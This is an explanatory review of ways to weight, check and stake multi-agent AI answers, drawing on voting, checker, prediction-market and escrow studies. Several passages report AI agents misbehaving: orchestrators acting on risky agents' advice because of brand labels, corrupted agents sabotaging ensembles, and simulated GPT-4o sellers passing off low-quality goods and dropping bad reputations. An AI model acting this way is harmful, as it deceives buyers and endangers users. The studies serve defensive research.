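Suppose two agents each pass 80 of the same 100 tasks. They have the same record whether they fail the same 20 tasks or two separate sets of 20. If they fail the same tasks, the second agent adds nothing, but if their failures don't overlap, at least one agent succeeds on every task. To tell these cases apart, the orchestrator has to compare the agents' results task by task. Ten agents make 45 pairs to compare, and a hundred make 4,950. If the orchestrator sends each task to only one agent, there are no shared results to compare.

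Record-based weights can be worse than equal ones if they are set without accounting for overlap between the agents' errors. In the earlier example, agent A had an error variance of 1 and agent B had 1.44. Suppose a copy of A is added whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with A's, while B's errors remain independent of both.

| Method | Weight of A | Weight of A's copy | Weight of B | Error variance |
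|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual records | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.592 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Best possible weights | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.554 |

Agent B has the worst record but should get the largest weight, because it is the only agent whose errors are independent of the others'. Weighting agents by their individual records counts Agent A's evidence almost twice.

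Voting has the same problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the best weight for an agent with accuracy *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) if agents err independently, but the proof does not cover agents that share errors.

An orchestrator could estimate the correlations and adjust for them, but these estimates are noisy too. Smith and Wallis's results support the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights. Kohli's correlation-adjusted weights closed 21% of the gap to independent voting on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. It may be safer to use something the orchestrator already knows, such as which model each agent runs on. Zhang and colleagues do this when they limit each clone group's combined weight.

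### Measuring the value of disagreement

Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, give an exact formula for how much an ensemble gains from disagreement:

ensemble error = average error of the members − diversity

For probability forecasts, error here is the Brier score. Diversity is the average squared gap between each member's forecast and the ensemble's. Suppose three agents forecast that a patch will pass its tests with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and it passes. Their errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The ensemble's forecast is 0.6, so the diversity is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.06. The ensemble's error is 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16.

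An average of forecasts is therefore never worse than its typical member, though it can be much worse than its best one. If all the agents give the same forecast, diversity is zero and averaging does not help, however many agents there are. Disagreement alone does not help either, since an agent that guesses at random increases the average error as well as the diversity.

The formula also holds for unequal weights. Krogh and Vedelsby show that the best weight for a member can be zero if that member is too inaccurate or too similar to the others. Diversity depends only on the forecasts, so an orchestrator can measure it before any outcomes are available, but estimating each agent's accuracy requires graded results.

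Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best mix of AI forecasters. They tested four general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on forecasting. The models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, such as whether Discord would announce plans to sell shares to the public before July 2025. Every model received background research on each question and made three separate forecasts. The researchers graded the forecasts on a rescaled logarithmic scale, with 0 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight.

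Aitchison and colleagues then tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5. To measure how much each model contributed, they removed that model and found the best team from the rest.

| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points lost without it |
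|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | about 1.7 |
| Trained gpt-oss-120b | 2 | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 ranked third when the models forecast alone, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other general-purpose models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could largely replace the other.

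The paper does not show how much of the best team's gain came from accuracy and how much from diversity, but its results for three-model mixes give some indication. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points. According to *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Thinking Machines' earlier account of the same work, that model was only marginally more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, so most of the larger gain probably came from diversity.

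These figures are rough because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which inflates its score, and they give no confidence intervals. The study also supports only part of the case for equal weights. The best team gave one model double weight and left another out, and the paper reports no score for a team with one forecast from each model. The study is better evidence for rewarding agents that differ from one another as well as agents that are accurate.

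### When equal weights fail

Supporters of weighting by record reply that a plain average works only if no member is very bad. If the second agent in the first example had an error variance of 9 instead of 1.44, the plain average would have an error variance of 2.5, compared with 1 for the first agent alone. For two independent agents, the average beats the better agent only if the worse agent's error variance is less than three times as large.

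*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated panels of judges that made independent errors, including some judges that were weak or wrong more often than right. In one setup, accuracy was 59.7% with equal votes and 72.6% with learned weights. In another, it rose from 52.0% to 61.1%. Hostile agents can do more damage than weak ones because they can all support the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues' reputation scores, for example, helped far more when most agents were adversaries than when all were honest.

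Equal weighting does not always win in forecasting studies. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the simple average. Cooke's performance weights also beat equal weights in most of Colson and Cooke's tests on held-back questions. One compromise is to exclude agents with very poor records and count the rest equally. The orchestrator then has to identify only the worst agents, which takes much less data than estimating a precise weight for every agent.

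Equal voting also gives more influence to whoever can add more agents. An owner who runs eleven copies of one agent can outvote ten agents from ten other owners. This can happen without bad intent. If a developer runs seven agents on one model and three on others, the first model's mistakes always have a majority. The orchestrator could instead give each model one vote, but on an open marketplace it may not know which model an agent uses.

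## The case for checking the work instead of the agent

Weighting agents by their record and counting them equally both set an answer's weight before anyone examines it. A third view is that the weight should depend on evidence about the answer itself. If a software patch passes a thorough set of tests, it should not matter whether the agent that wrote it has a good record, a bad one or none.

One reason to check the work is that an agent with a good record can still fail. Its owner may have moved it to a cheaper model, a web page may have fed it false instructions, or it may have earned trust in order to abuse it. Another reason is that agents can be impersonated. An orchestrator looks up an agent's record by name, so anyone who can fake the name gets the benefit of the record.

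### Trusting a name over the evidence

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems, each made up of an orchestrator model and a harness, the software it uses to call other agents. In every task the orchestrator could consult four agents, one with a risky goal and three that served the user. In most tasks the orchestrator also saw labels giving each agent's model, its tier (top or budget) or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers sometimes swapped these labels.

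The orchestrator still acted on the risky response in an average of 72.0% of cases where another agent's evidence contradicted it, with a range of 48% to 100% across the systems. Labels also affected which responses the orchestrator received. It received the risky one in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. When the orchestrator had to consult all four agents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of the tasks where one agent recommended a dangerous action, but that safer response decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

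Late checks did little good. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Once an agent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

Mao and colleagues then tested three defences with one orchestrator model in three harnesses, scoring each on eight measures of vulnerability. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of the 24 results, but harm at the end of the task fell in only one harness and rose slightly in the other two. Attesting identities, or proving that the labels are genuine, increased the final harm in all three. Attestation makes a label more credible without making the agent's answer any safer. Forcing a check before any action improved six of the eight measures in two harnesses, but only two in the third, which seldom passed safer responses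 back to the orchestrator.

The labels in these tests were brand names, and the orchestrators had no scored history. The results therefore show the danger of trusting a name, but not that a well-kept record misleads. However, a record-based system also needs proven identities to attach scores to the right agents, and in these tests a proven identity made the outcome worse.

### How MiniRep combines a check with a record

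In the circle problem described earlier, three trusted agents give a wrong answer and outvote seven others. The problem comes from MiniRep, a system that keeps a record for each agent but examines the current answers before it uses the records.

It first gives every answer a quality score between 0 and 1. Part of the score reflects agreement with other agents, counting copies of one model as a single source. The larger part, normally three-quarters, is an estimate of whether the answer is correct, from a small language model that Zhang and colleagues trained as a checker. A second, much smaller network looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone already agrees, and produces a risk score. MiniRep then adjusts the weight from the agent's record:

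current weight = stored weight × exp(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

It cuts the weight much further if it has blocked the answer or recently flagged the agent. Next comes the cap on clone groups. The combined weight of *m* agents on the same model cannot exceed

largest weight in the group × (1 + 0.15 × (√*m* − 1))

Three equal agents on one model therefore get at most 1.11 times the weight of one.

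In the earlier example, each of the three trusted agents has a score of 0.9 and each of the other seven has 0.35. Suppose the three run on one model and the seven on another. The checks give the right answer a quality of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, and find no sign of manipulation. The median quality is 0.7, so the adjustment multiplies each trusted agent's weight by exp(−1.2), or about 0.30, and leaves the others unchanged.

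| | Weight behind (3, 1), wrong | Weight behind (3, −1), right |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 2.70 | 2.45 |
| Records and clone cap | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Records and quality | 0.81 | 2.45 |
| Records, quality and clone cap | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The cap alone makes things worse here, because it shrinks the larger group more. The cap would have been enough if the seven agents had run on seven different models. The quality adjustment recovers the right answer in either case, provided the checker can tell the two answers apart. The example leaves out MiniRep's final step, which keeps only seven of the ten agents and tries to include at least three different models.

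MiniRep then updates the records with the same quality and risk scores. An agent's recent quality drops faster than it recovers, and a flagged agent has reduced influence for at least three tasks. Because the scores come from the checker rather than from known answers, a biased checker would distort both the records and the current decision.

### What the MiniRep tests found

Zhang and colleagues ran ten agents, three of them corrupted, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets: GoEmotions (identifying the emotions in a short text), MATH (competition math problems), and HumanEval Pro (Python programming). They tried seven kinds of attack, four mixes of strong and weak models, and four choices of which agents to corrupt, for a total of 112 attack conditions per dataset. All methods received the same stored answers and differed only in how they combined them. The table compares MiniRep with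 the best of seven other methods, in percent.

| Dataset and measure | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, exact match | 21.50 (Beta score) | 21.75 | 19.59 (Beta score) | 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42 (majority) | 34.42 | 34.87 (Beta score) | 33.94 |
| MATH | 59.25 (majority) | 66.75 | 54.37 (Beta score) | 61.95 |
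| HumanEval Pro | 79.50 (majority) | 77.75 | 77.92 (EigenTrust) | 78.15 |

The other methods follow the pattern noted earlier. Among them, a plain majority vote was best on three of the four measures without an attack, and a record-based method was best on all four under attack.

MiniRep's clearest gain is on MATH, where it leads by about 7.5 points with or without an attack. Elsewhere the results are mixed. It trails the majority vote by about two points on two measures without an attack, and it leads by only 0.23 points on HumanEval Pro under attack. When all the agents on MATH were weak, MiniRep scored 35.7% under attack, slightly below the Beta score's 36.0%.

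The system did better at judging answers than at catching attackers. On MATH the checker rated about 98% of the sabotaged answers as low quality, while the detector that combines correctness and manipulation flagged only about 35% of them. The checker also gave low ratings to about 45% of the other answers, many of which may have been wrong. The checker was trained on five of the seven kinds of attack, but MiniRep kept its lead on MATH for the two left out of its training.

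All these figures are point estimates. The 112 conditions reuse the same 100 tasks, so they are not independent trials. The tests compared whole systems, so they do not show how much of the gain came from checking the current answer. They also relied on the orchestrator knowing which agents share a model, and did not include debate between agents.

### Can a checker do better than the agents?

Critics reply that checking an answer may be as hard as producing it. If a checker knows enough to grade the answer, the orchestrator could assign it the task instead. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede this about their own judge model.

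For some tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing it. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, while solving one takes much longer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to the P-versus-NP distinction in computer science, which separates finding a solution from confirming one. Checking a fact, however, depends on what the model has learned. A model may recognise a name that it could not recall, but if it never learned the fact, it has nothing to check the answer against.

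*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of checking across 37 open models and nine benchmarks, as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain is under 3 points.

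Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in other subjects. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a closely related model. Checking therefore has the same problem of shared errors as voting, and an orchestrator should choose a checker unlike the agent whose work it checks.

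Self-checking still has some value. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check their own solutions to hard, open-ended mathematics problems. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had written correctly. Accepting every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have caught some of their own errors.

When the answer is a program or a file, an agent can write an automatic test for it. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that such tests accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. Most of the false rejections the researchers analysed came from tests that rejected every solution to their task. An orchestrator using such a test would discard good work from every agent, regardless of the agent's track record.

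### When a check pays

How much time and money a check takes depends mostly on whether a program can do it. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), running code to test a rule takes microseconds, while an AI judge takes seconds and uses tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The paper gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. *Sherlock* (2025) found that using a single checker on a single output could multiply the delay by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2.

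The earlier example of a $5 check assumed that it catches every failure. Real checks miss some failures and reject some good work. Such a check pays if

error rate × share of failures caught × damage

is larger than

cost of the check + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the agent fails on 10% of jobs, a failure does $100 of damage, and the check costs $5 and catches 80% of failures. The check also rejects 10% of good work, and redoing a job costs $20. The check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × $100 = $8 per job and costs $5 + 0.9 × 0.1 × $20 = $6.80, so it is worth running. If the agent fails on only 5% of jobs, the check saves $4 and costs $6.90.

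The table shows the error rate above which a check is worth running. The last two rows use the example's rates of missed failures and false alarms.

| Type of check | Damage $100 | Damage $1,000 | Damage $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, costs $5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Imperfect, costs $5 | 8.5% | 0.87% | 0.087% |
| Imperfect, costs 1 cent | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.025% |

Making the check almost free lowers the threshold by only about 70%, because false alarms still cost money. When a failure would do $10,000 of damage, even the imperfect $5 check is worth running on an agent that fails once in 1,000 jobs.

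The calculation needs an error rate, and the agent's track record is an obvious source. Someone who opposes using track records to weight agents' answers may still need them to decide which work to check.

In an ensemble, the votes can also help show which decisions to check. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated this for nine agents voting yes or no. In their calculation, each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case out of ten, all nine rely on the same bad evidence and are each wrong 80% of the time. Without checks, the majority is wrong in 11.6% of cases. A checker that errs 2% of the time and can check about a quarter of cases lowers this to 9.1% if it picks cases at random and to 7.9% if it picks those with the closest votes.

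If the bad evidence makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, checking close votes is worse than checking at random. It leaves 10.0% of decisions wrong, compared with 9.4% for random checks and 6.7% for the best policy, which checks unanimous votes first. Almost a quarter of unanimous votes are wrong, because all nine agents are wrong together 39% of the time under bad evidence but right together only 13% of the time in ordinary cases.

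Krishnamaneni and Kurni also consider a checker that relies on the same bad evidence as the agents and is always wrong when they share a failure. In the 80% case, using this checker on every decision gives 11.8% errors, slightly more than no checking. These are exact calculations for an invented ensemble, so an operator would have to measure the error rates of real agents and checkers before choosing a policy.

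### Too much checking and too little

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes a game in which agents can lose out by either checking or trusting each other. Four agents must assemble a four-part password to escape, and each knows only its own part. Checking another agent's part costs a coin. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Survivors of a successful escape keep their remaining coins as their score. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth, including when it made mistakes.

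When the scripted agent was always right, the four more capable of the six models checked about 60% to 85% less than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost as often with memory as without, 5.7 times per game compared with 6.2. It had the lowest score in every scenario, including all five in which the scripted agent sometimes failed. In those five, 99% of its deaths came from random elimination after nobody had submitted a password.

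The game is designed to penalize delay, unlike many real tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the two smaller models, so its poor scores may have other causes. GPT-5.4 mini, the other small model, formed little trust too, but it made few checks from the start and outscored both Claude models when the scripted agent was reliable. Constant checking and indecision therefore seem to have done more harm than lack of trust.

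A track record can also help an agent decide whose work to check. After the scripted agent failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that agent, compared with 7% without any history. It had the highest score in every scenario. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also concentrated its checks on the failing agent, and its scores fell sharply when failures were repeated. Chen ran only five or ten series of games per condition, so the comparisons between models are rough.

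Teams can also check too little. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how to trade one goal against the other.

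With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but the researchers observed them rather than assigning them, so the figure does not establish cause. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

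Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Srinivasan and colleagues had most success when the manager wrote a safety document for the whole system and made one programmer responsible for meeting its requirements, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Checking each agent's part can miss a fault in the whole, so a system that relies on checking needs an agent responsible for testing the finished product and free to fix any faults it finds.

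## The case for stakes and markets

With records, votes and checks, the orchestrator has to work out whom to trust, although the agent or its owner often has more information. An owner knows when its agent has just moved to a cheaper model, and an agent may have found the one document that settles a question. The fourth view is that anyone who wants influence should put up a stake to get it. An agent that is only guessing then has a reason to stake little or stay out.

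Agents can stake money on their forecasts by attaching a wager to each one or by trading in a prediction market, whose price serves as the group's forecast. On an agent marketplace, a seller can place money in escrow with the platform until the buyer has seen the goods.

### Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule

A prediction market sells shares that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, so a price of 0.7 amounts to a 70% forecast. In a market with only a few agents, an agent may have nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson solved this with the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), an automatic trader that always quotes a price. The market's operator funds this trader.

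The rule counts the yes and no shares it has sold and computes

cost = *b* × ln(exp(yes shares / *b*) + exp(no shares / *b*))

An agent pays the difference between the cost after its trade and the cost before it. The current price of a yes share is

price = exp(yes shares / *b*) / (exp(yes shares / *b*) + exp(no shares / *b*))

*LOPMM* (2026) gives both formulas for any number of outcomes. The operator chooses *b*, and the larger *b* is, the more shares agents must buy to move the price.

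Suppose *b* is 100 and the price that a software patch will pass its tests starts at 0.5. An agent that puts the chance at 0.8 buys yes shares until the price reaches 0.8, which takes 139 shares and costs 92. If the patch passes, the shares pay 139 and the agent earns 47. If it fails, the agent loses the 92. As *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains, the profit is always the change in a logarithmic score:

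profit = *b* × ln(new probability of the actual outcome / old probability)

The table shows why this agent should stop at 0.8.

| Price after the trade | Profit if the patch passes | Profit if it fails | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 34 | −51 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 47 | −92 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 59 | −161 | 14.8 |

An agent that agrees with the price has nothing to gain from trading, so ten copies of the first agent, all with a belief of 0.8, would not move the price. In a majority vote, they would add ten votes.

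The operator's result depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many trades come between. In the example, the operator loses 47 if the patch passes and gains 92 if it fails. If the true chance of passing is 0.8, the operator pays an average of 19.3 for the better forecast. If all outcomes start with equal prices, the operator's largest possible loss is *b* times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, or 69 for two outcomes and 230 for ten.

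### Wealth as a weight

Traders' balances are also a track record. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who bet against one another using the Kelly rule, which sets each bet to maximise the long-run growth of the trader's wealth. At price *m*, a trader who believes the probability of yes is *p* stakes (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) of its wealth on yes if *p* is above *m*, or (*m* − *p*) / *m* on no if *p* is below *m*. These bets balance when the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth.

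Two agents with equal wealth and beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore produce a price of 0.6. The first stakes half its wealth on yes and the second stakes a third of its wealth on no. Once the outcome is known, each agent has

new wealth = old wealth × its probability for the actual outcome / price

If the answer is yes, the first agent's share of the total rises from one half to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or two thirds, and the second agent's share falls to one third. If each agent assigns the same probability to the next question as before, the price will be 0.67.

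This is the multiplicative weights method with the logarithmic score as the loss, a rate of 1, and division by the price as the rescaling step. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1 / that trader's starting share of the wealth). For ten traders who start with equal wealth, that limit is about 2.3 over any number of questions, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. *Condorcet Markets* (2023) notes that when traders have equal wealth, the price is the plain average of their beliefs. A market that starts this way counts agents equally at first and moves towards weighting them by record as results come in.

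In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 traders equal wealth and fixed beliefs about an event's probability, scattered between 0 and 1. After the event happened in 10 of 15 trials, the traders' wealth followed a beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6, the same one the Beta reputation score would use for those results. When every trader bet only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price depended more on recent results, much as it would with a forgetting factor of 0.96.

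Markets penalize overconfidence more harshly than a Beta score does. A Kelly trader that is certain of an outcome bets all its wealth on it, and if it is wrong, it permanently loses all its influence.

### Weighted-score wagering

Agents can also stake money without trading. Lambert and co-authors proposed a rule in 2008 under which each agent submits a forecast and a wager, and agents that score above average collect from those below. In the form that *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) gives, the rule amounts to

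payout = wager × (agent's score − average score of all agents, weighted by wager)

Suppose three agents forecast that a patch will pass, and it does. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The weighted average is 0.795.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Wager | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Score | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Payout | +1.95 | +0.90 | −2.85 |

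The payouts add up to zero, so the operator needs no subsidy, and no agent can lose more than its wager. An agent earns the most by forecasting honestly because, as *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) explains, its payment is a linear function of its own proper score. This assumes that agents do not cooperate. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), Lambert and co-authors also proved that, when all wagers are equal, any smooth payout rule must take this form if it balances the budget, rewards honesty, treats agents alike and never pays an agent more because a rival improves.

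The wagers themselves reveal little. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that an agent should wager as much as the rules allow if it expects to beat the average, and nothing if it does not. Their alternative, WALLA, compares each agent only with the others and charges for large wagers:

payout = wager × (agent's score − others' score) − rate × wager²

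The best wager is now the agent's expected lead over the others divided by twice the rate. At a rate of 0.01, an agent that expects to lead by 0.1 should wager 5, and one that expects to lead by 0.2 should wager 10. The combined forecast then uses the wagers as weights. The drawback is that the operator may have to add money, up to 25 per question at this rate if scores are between 0 and 1.

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with small open models. Each model had an added network that read its internal state and learned from past payouts how much to wager. In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered questions about biomedical research, and one copy, chosen at random for each question, received the relevant abstract. A plain average of their forecasts was right 67.2% of the time. Weighting by wager raised this to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% the model achieves when it always has the abstract.

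A track record could not have done this, because all eight copies would earn the same record over many questions. The best argument for stakes is that a wager can reflect what an agent knows about the question at hand, rather than just how it usually performs.

The advantage was smaller when four different models answered without extra information. On medical exam questions, weighting by wager scored 81.2%, compared with 76.5% for the plain average and 79.8% for the best single model. On MMLU it scored 86.8%, between the plain average at 85.2% and the best single model at 87.2%. The networks learned to wager by training on questions with known answers, so this method needs graded work, as weighting by track record does.

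### Language models as traders

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the public prediction market Manifold forecast more accurately than language models on 208 questions. The market's closing price had a Brier score of 0.098, while the models' average forecast had a score of 0.266 (lower is better). Closing prices benefit from late news, but even at matching dates the models' scores were about twice as high as the market's. The comparison does not isolate the effect of stakes, because Manifold's traders differ from the models in many other ways.

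*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can pool information by trading. It ran 4,076 markets under the LMSR with *b* set to 100. Three agents traded in turn, each with £1,000 and part of the information. In the easiest setting, each agent saw one of three signals, and the answer was yes if at least two signals were yes. If the first agent saw a yes, it should move the price to 0.75. The next agent could infer the first signal from that price and, if its own signal was also yes, move the price to 1. In the hardest setting, each agent saw two of the three signals and had to draw conclusions from the price not moving.

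In the two easiest settings, the median market gave the correct answer a price close to 1. This fell to 0.73 in the third setting and to 0.5 in the hardest, no better than chance. Some markets also ended with a price close to 1 on the wrong answer. Most of these runs used smaller or older models, so Galanis added 576 markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets did better in the three easier settings. In the hardest, prices ended near 0.5 instead of strongly favoring the wrong answer.

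More capable agents earned higher profits, which supports using wealth as a weight. But the agents' combined information always determined the answer, so they could have solved every question by sharing what they knew. They tended not to share it. In 99% of markets, their public comments were shorter on average than their private reasoning, and allowing comments did not significantly improve the prices. When all the agents work for the same owner, an orchestrator would do better to have them share their evidence than to make them compete.

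Profits in real markets are a noisier sign of ability. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. An early version of Grok 4.20 led after the first month with a loss of 4.4% but finished second, behind GLM-4.7, with a loss of 20.0%. The two worst models stayed at the bottom throughout. On Polymarket, another exchange, the same models lost only 1.1% on average over the last month, and one broke even by making no trades.

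A trader's balance depends on how well it forecasts, but also on when it trades, how much it stakes and the gap between buying and selling prices. Two months of trading was enough to identify the weakest models but not to rank the rest reliably.

### Escrow in a simulated marketplace

Most agents sell work rather than forecasts. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested escrow in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated marketplace with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. They ran each condition five times, with ten rounds per run. Sellers chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and how to advertise them, while the platform fixed the prices.

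| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the seller | $4 | $2 |
| Price | $8 | $3 |
| Value to the buyer | $12 | $4 |
| Escrow, if the seller offers it | $8 | $2 |

An honest sale earned the seller $4 for a high-quality product and $1 for a low-quality one. Selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned the seller $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and rated the seller with a thumbs up or down, which became public after a delay. Sellers with bad ratings could re-enter the market with a clean record.

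In one version of the market, these ratings were the only protection. In the other, sellers could also back a claim with escrow, which Lei and colleagues call a warrant. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge such a claim and received the escrow if it was false. A seller caught passing off low quality as high therefore lost $2 on the sale instead of earning $6. Cheating on a warranted product earns less than the $4 from honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims, because 6 − 8 × ¼ = 4.

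In the ratings-only market, Lei and colleagues also asked every seller in every round whether it would exploit five weaknesses of reputation systems.

| Weakness | What the seller would do | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell low quality in the final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Drop a bad reputation and start again | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Sell low quality before it has any ratings | 43.4% |
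| Value imbalance | Cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Cheat before bad ratings become visible | 16.2% |

These were forced choices between two answers in imagined situations. In the exit question, for example, sellers had to suppose that the market was about to close, and in the re-entry question, that they had many bad reviews from past fraud. The answers show what the model would consider doing, but only partly show what it did. Sellers did re-enter the market 10.6 times per run, though, and 26% of the units they listed were low quality but advertised as high quality.

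The next table compares the two versions of the market. In the last three rows, sellers could also exchange messages, and each run opened with bad financial news. All figures are averages per run. "Counterfeits" are low-quality goods sold as high-quality.

| News to sellers | Counterfeits, ratings only | Counterfeits, with escrow | Buyer utility, ratings only | Buyer utility, with escrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
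| None | 45.8 | 14.0 | $776 | $1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |

In runs without news, escrow cut counterfeit sales by more than two thirds and nearly doubled buyers' utility, meaning the value of what they received minus what they paid. Honest high-quality sales rose from 216 to 365 per run, and sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625. Sellers' stated reasoning also shifted from repairing damaged reputations to planning quality and advertising truthfully.

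Escrow gave much less protection in the price-war condition. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when competition squeezes profit margins. However, the price war existed only in the message to the sellers, and the platform's prices never changed. The counterfeit count with escrow also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.8 across five runs, so the difference from the other conditions may be partly due to chance.

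The experiment was also a hard test for ratings because buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer. A bad rating therefore did not reduce a seller's sales or income. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated every time, earning $54 a round from nine low-quality units instead of $16 from four high-quality ones sold honestly. Most sales were honest anyway. If buyers had avoided badly rated sellers, ratings alone might have worked better.

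No seller seems to have lost any escrow. The sellers' profit on the 14 remaining counterfeits was $84 per run, exactly $6 each, so no penalties were deducted. Either the sellers did not offer escrow on those products or the buyers did not challenge them. The threat of losing money apparently reduced counterfeiting, but the sellers' instructions also told them to maximise profit and spelled out the penalty. An agent without such instructions might pay less attention to its owner's money.

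### Wealth, judges and damage beyond the stake

Critics' first objection is that stakes give rich owners more influence. Suppose an agent with 99% of the money in a Kelly market always forecasts a probability of 0.4, and an agent with the other 1% always forecasts 0.8. The price starts at 0.404. If the events happen 80% of the time, the poorer agent needs only about 14 questions, on average, to have as much money as the richer one. This assumes that the rich owner adds no money. An owner who keeps refilling the account can stay influential however badly the agent forecasts.

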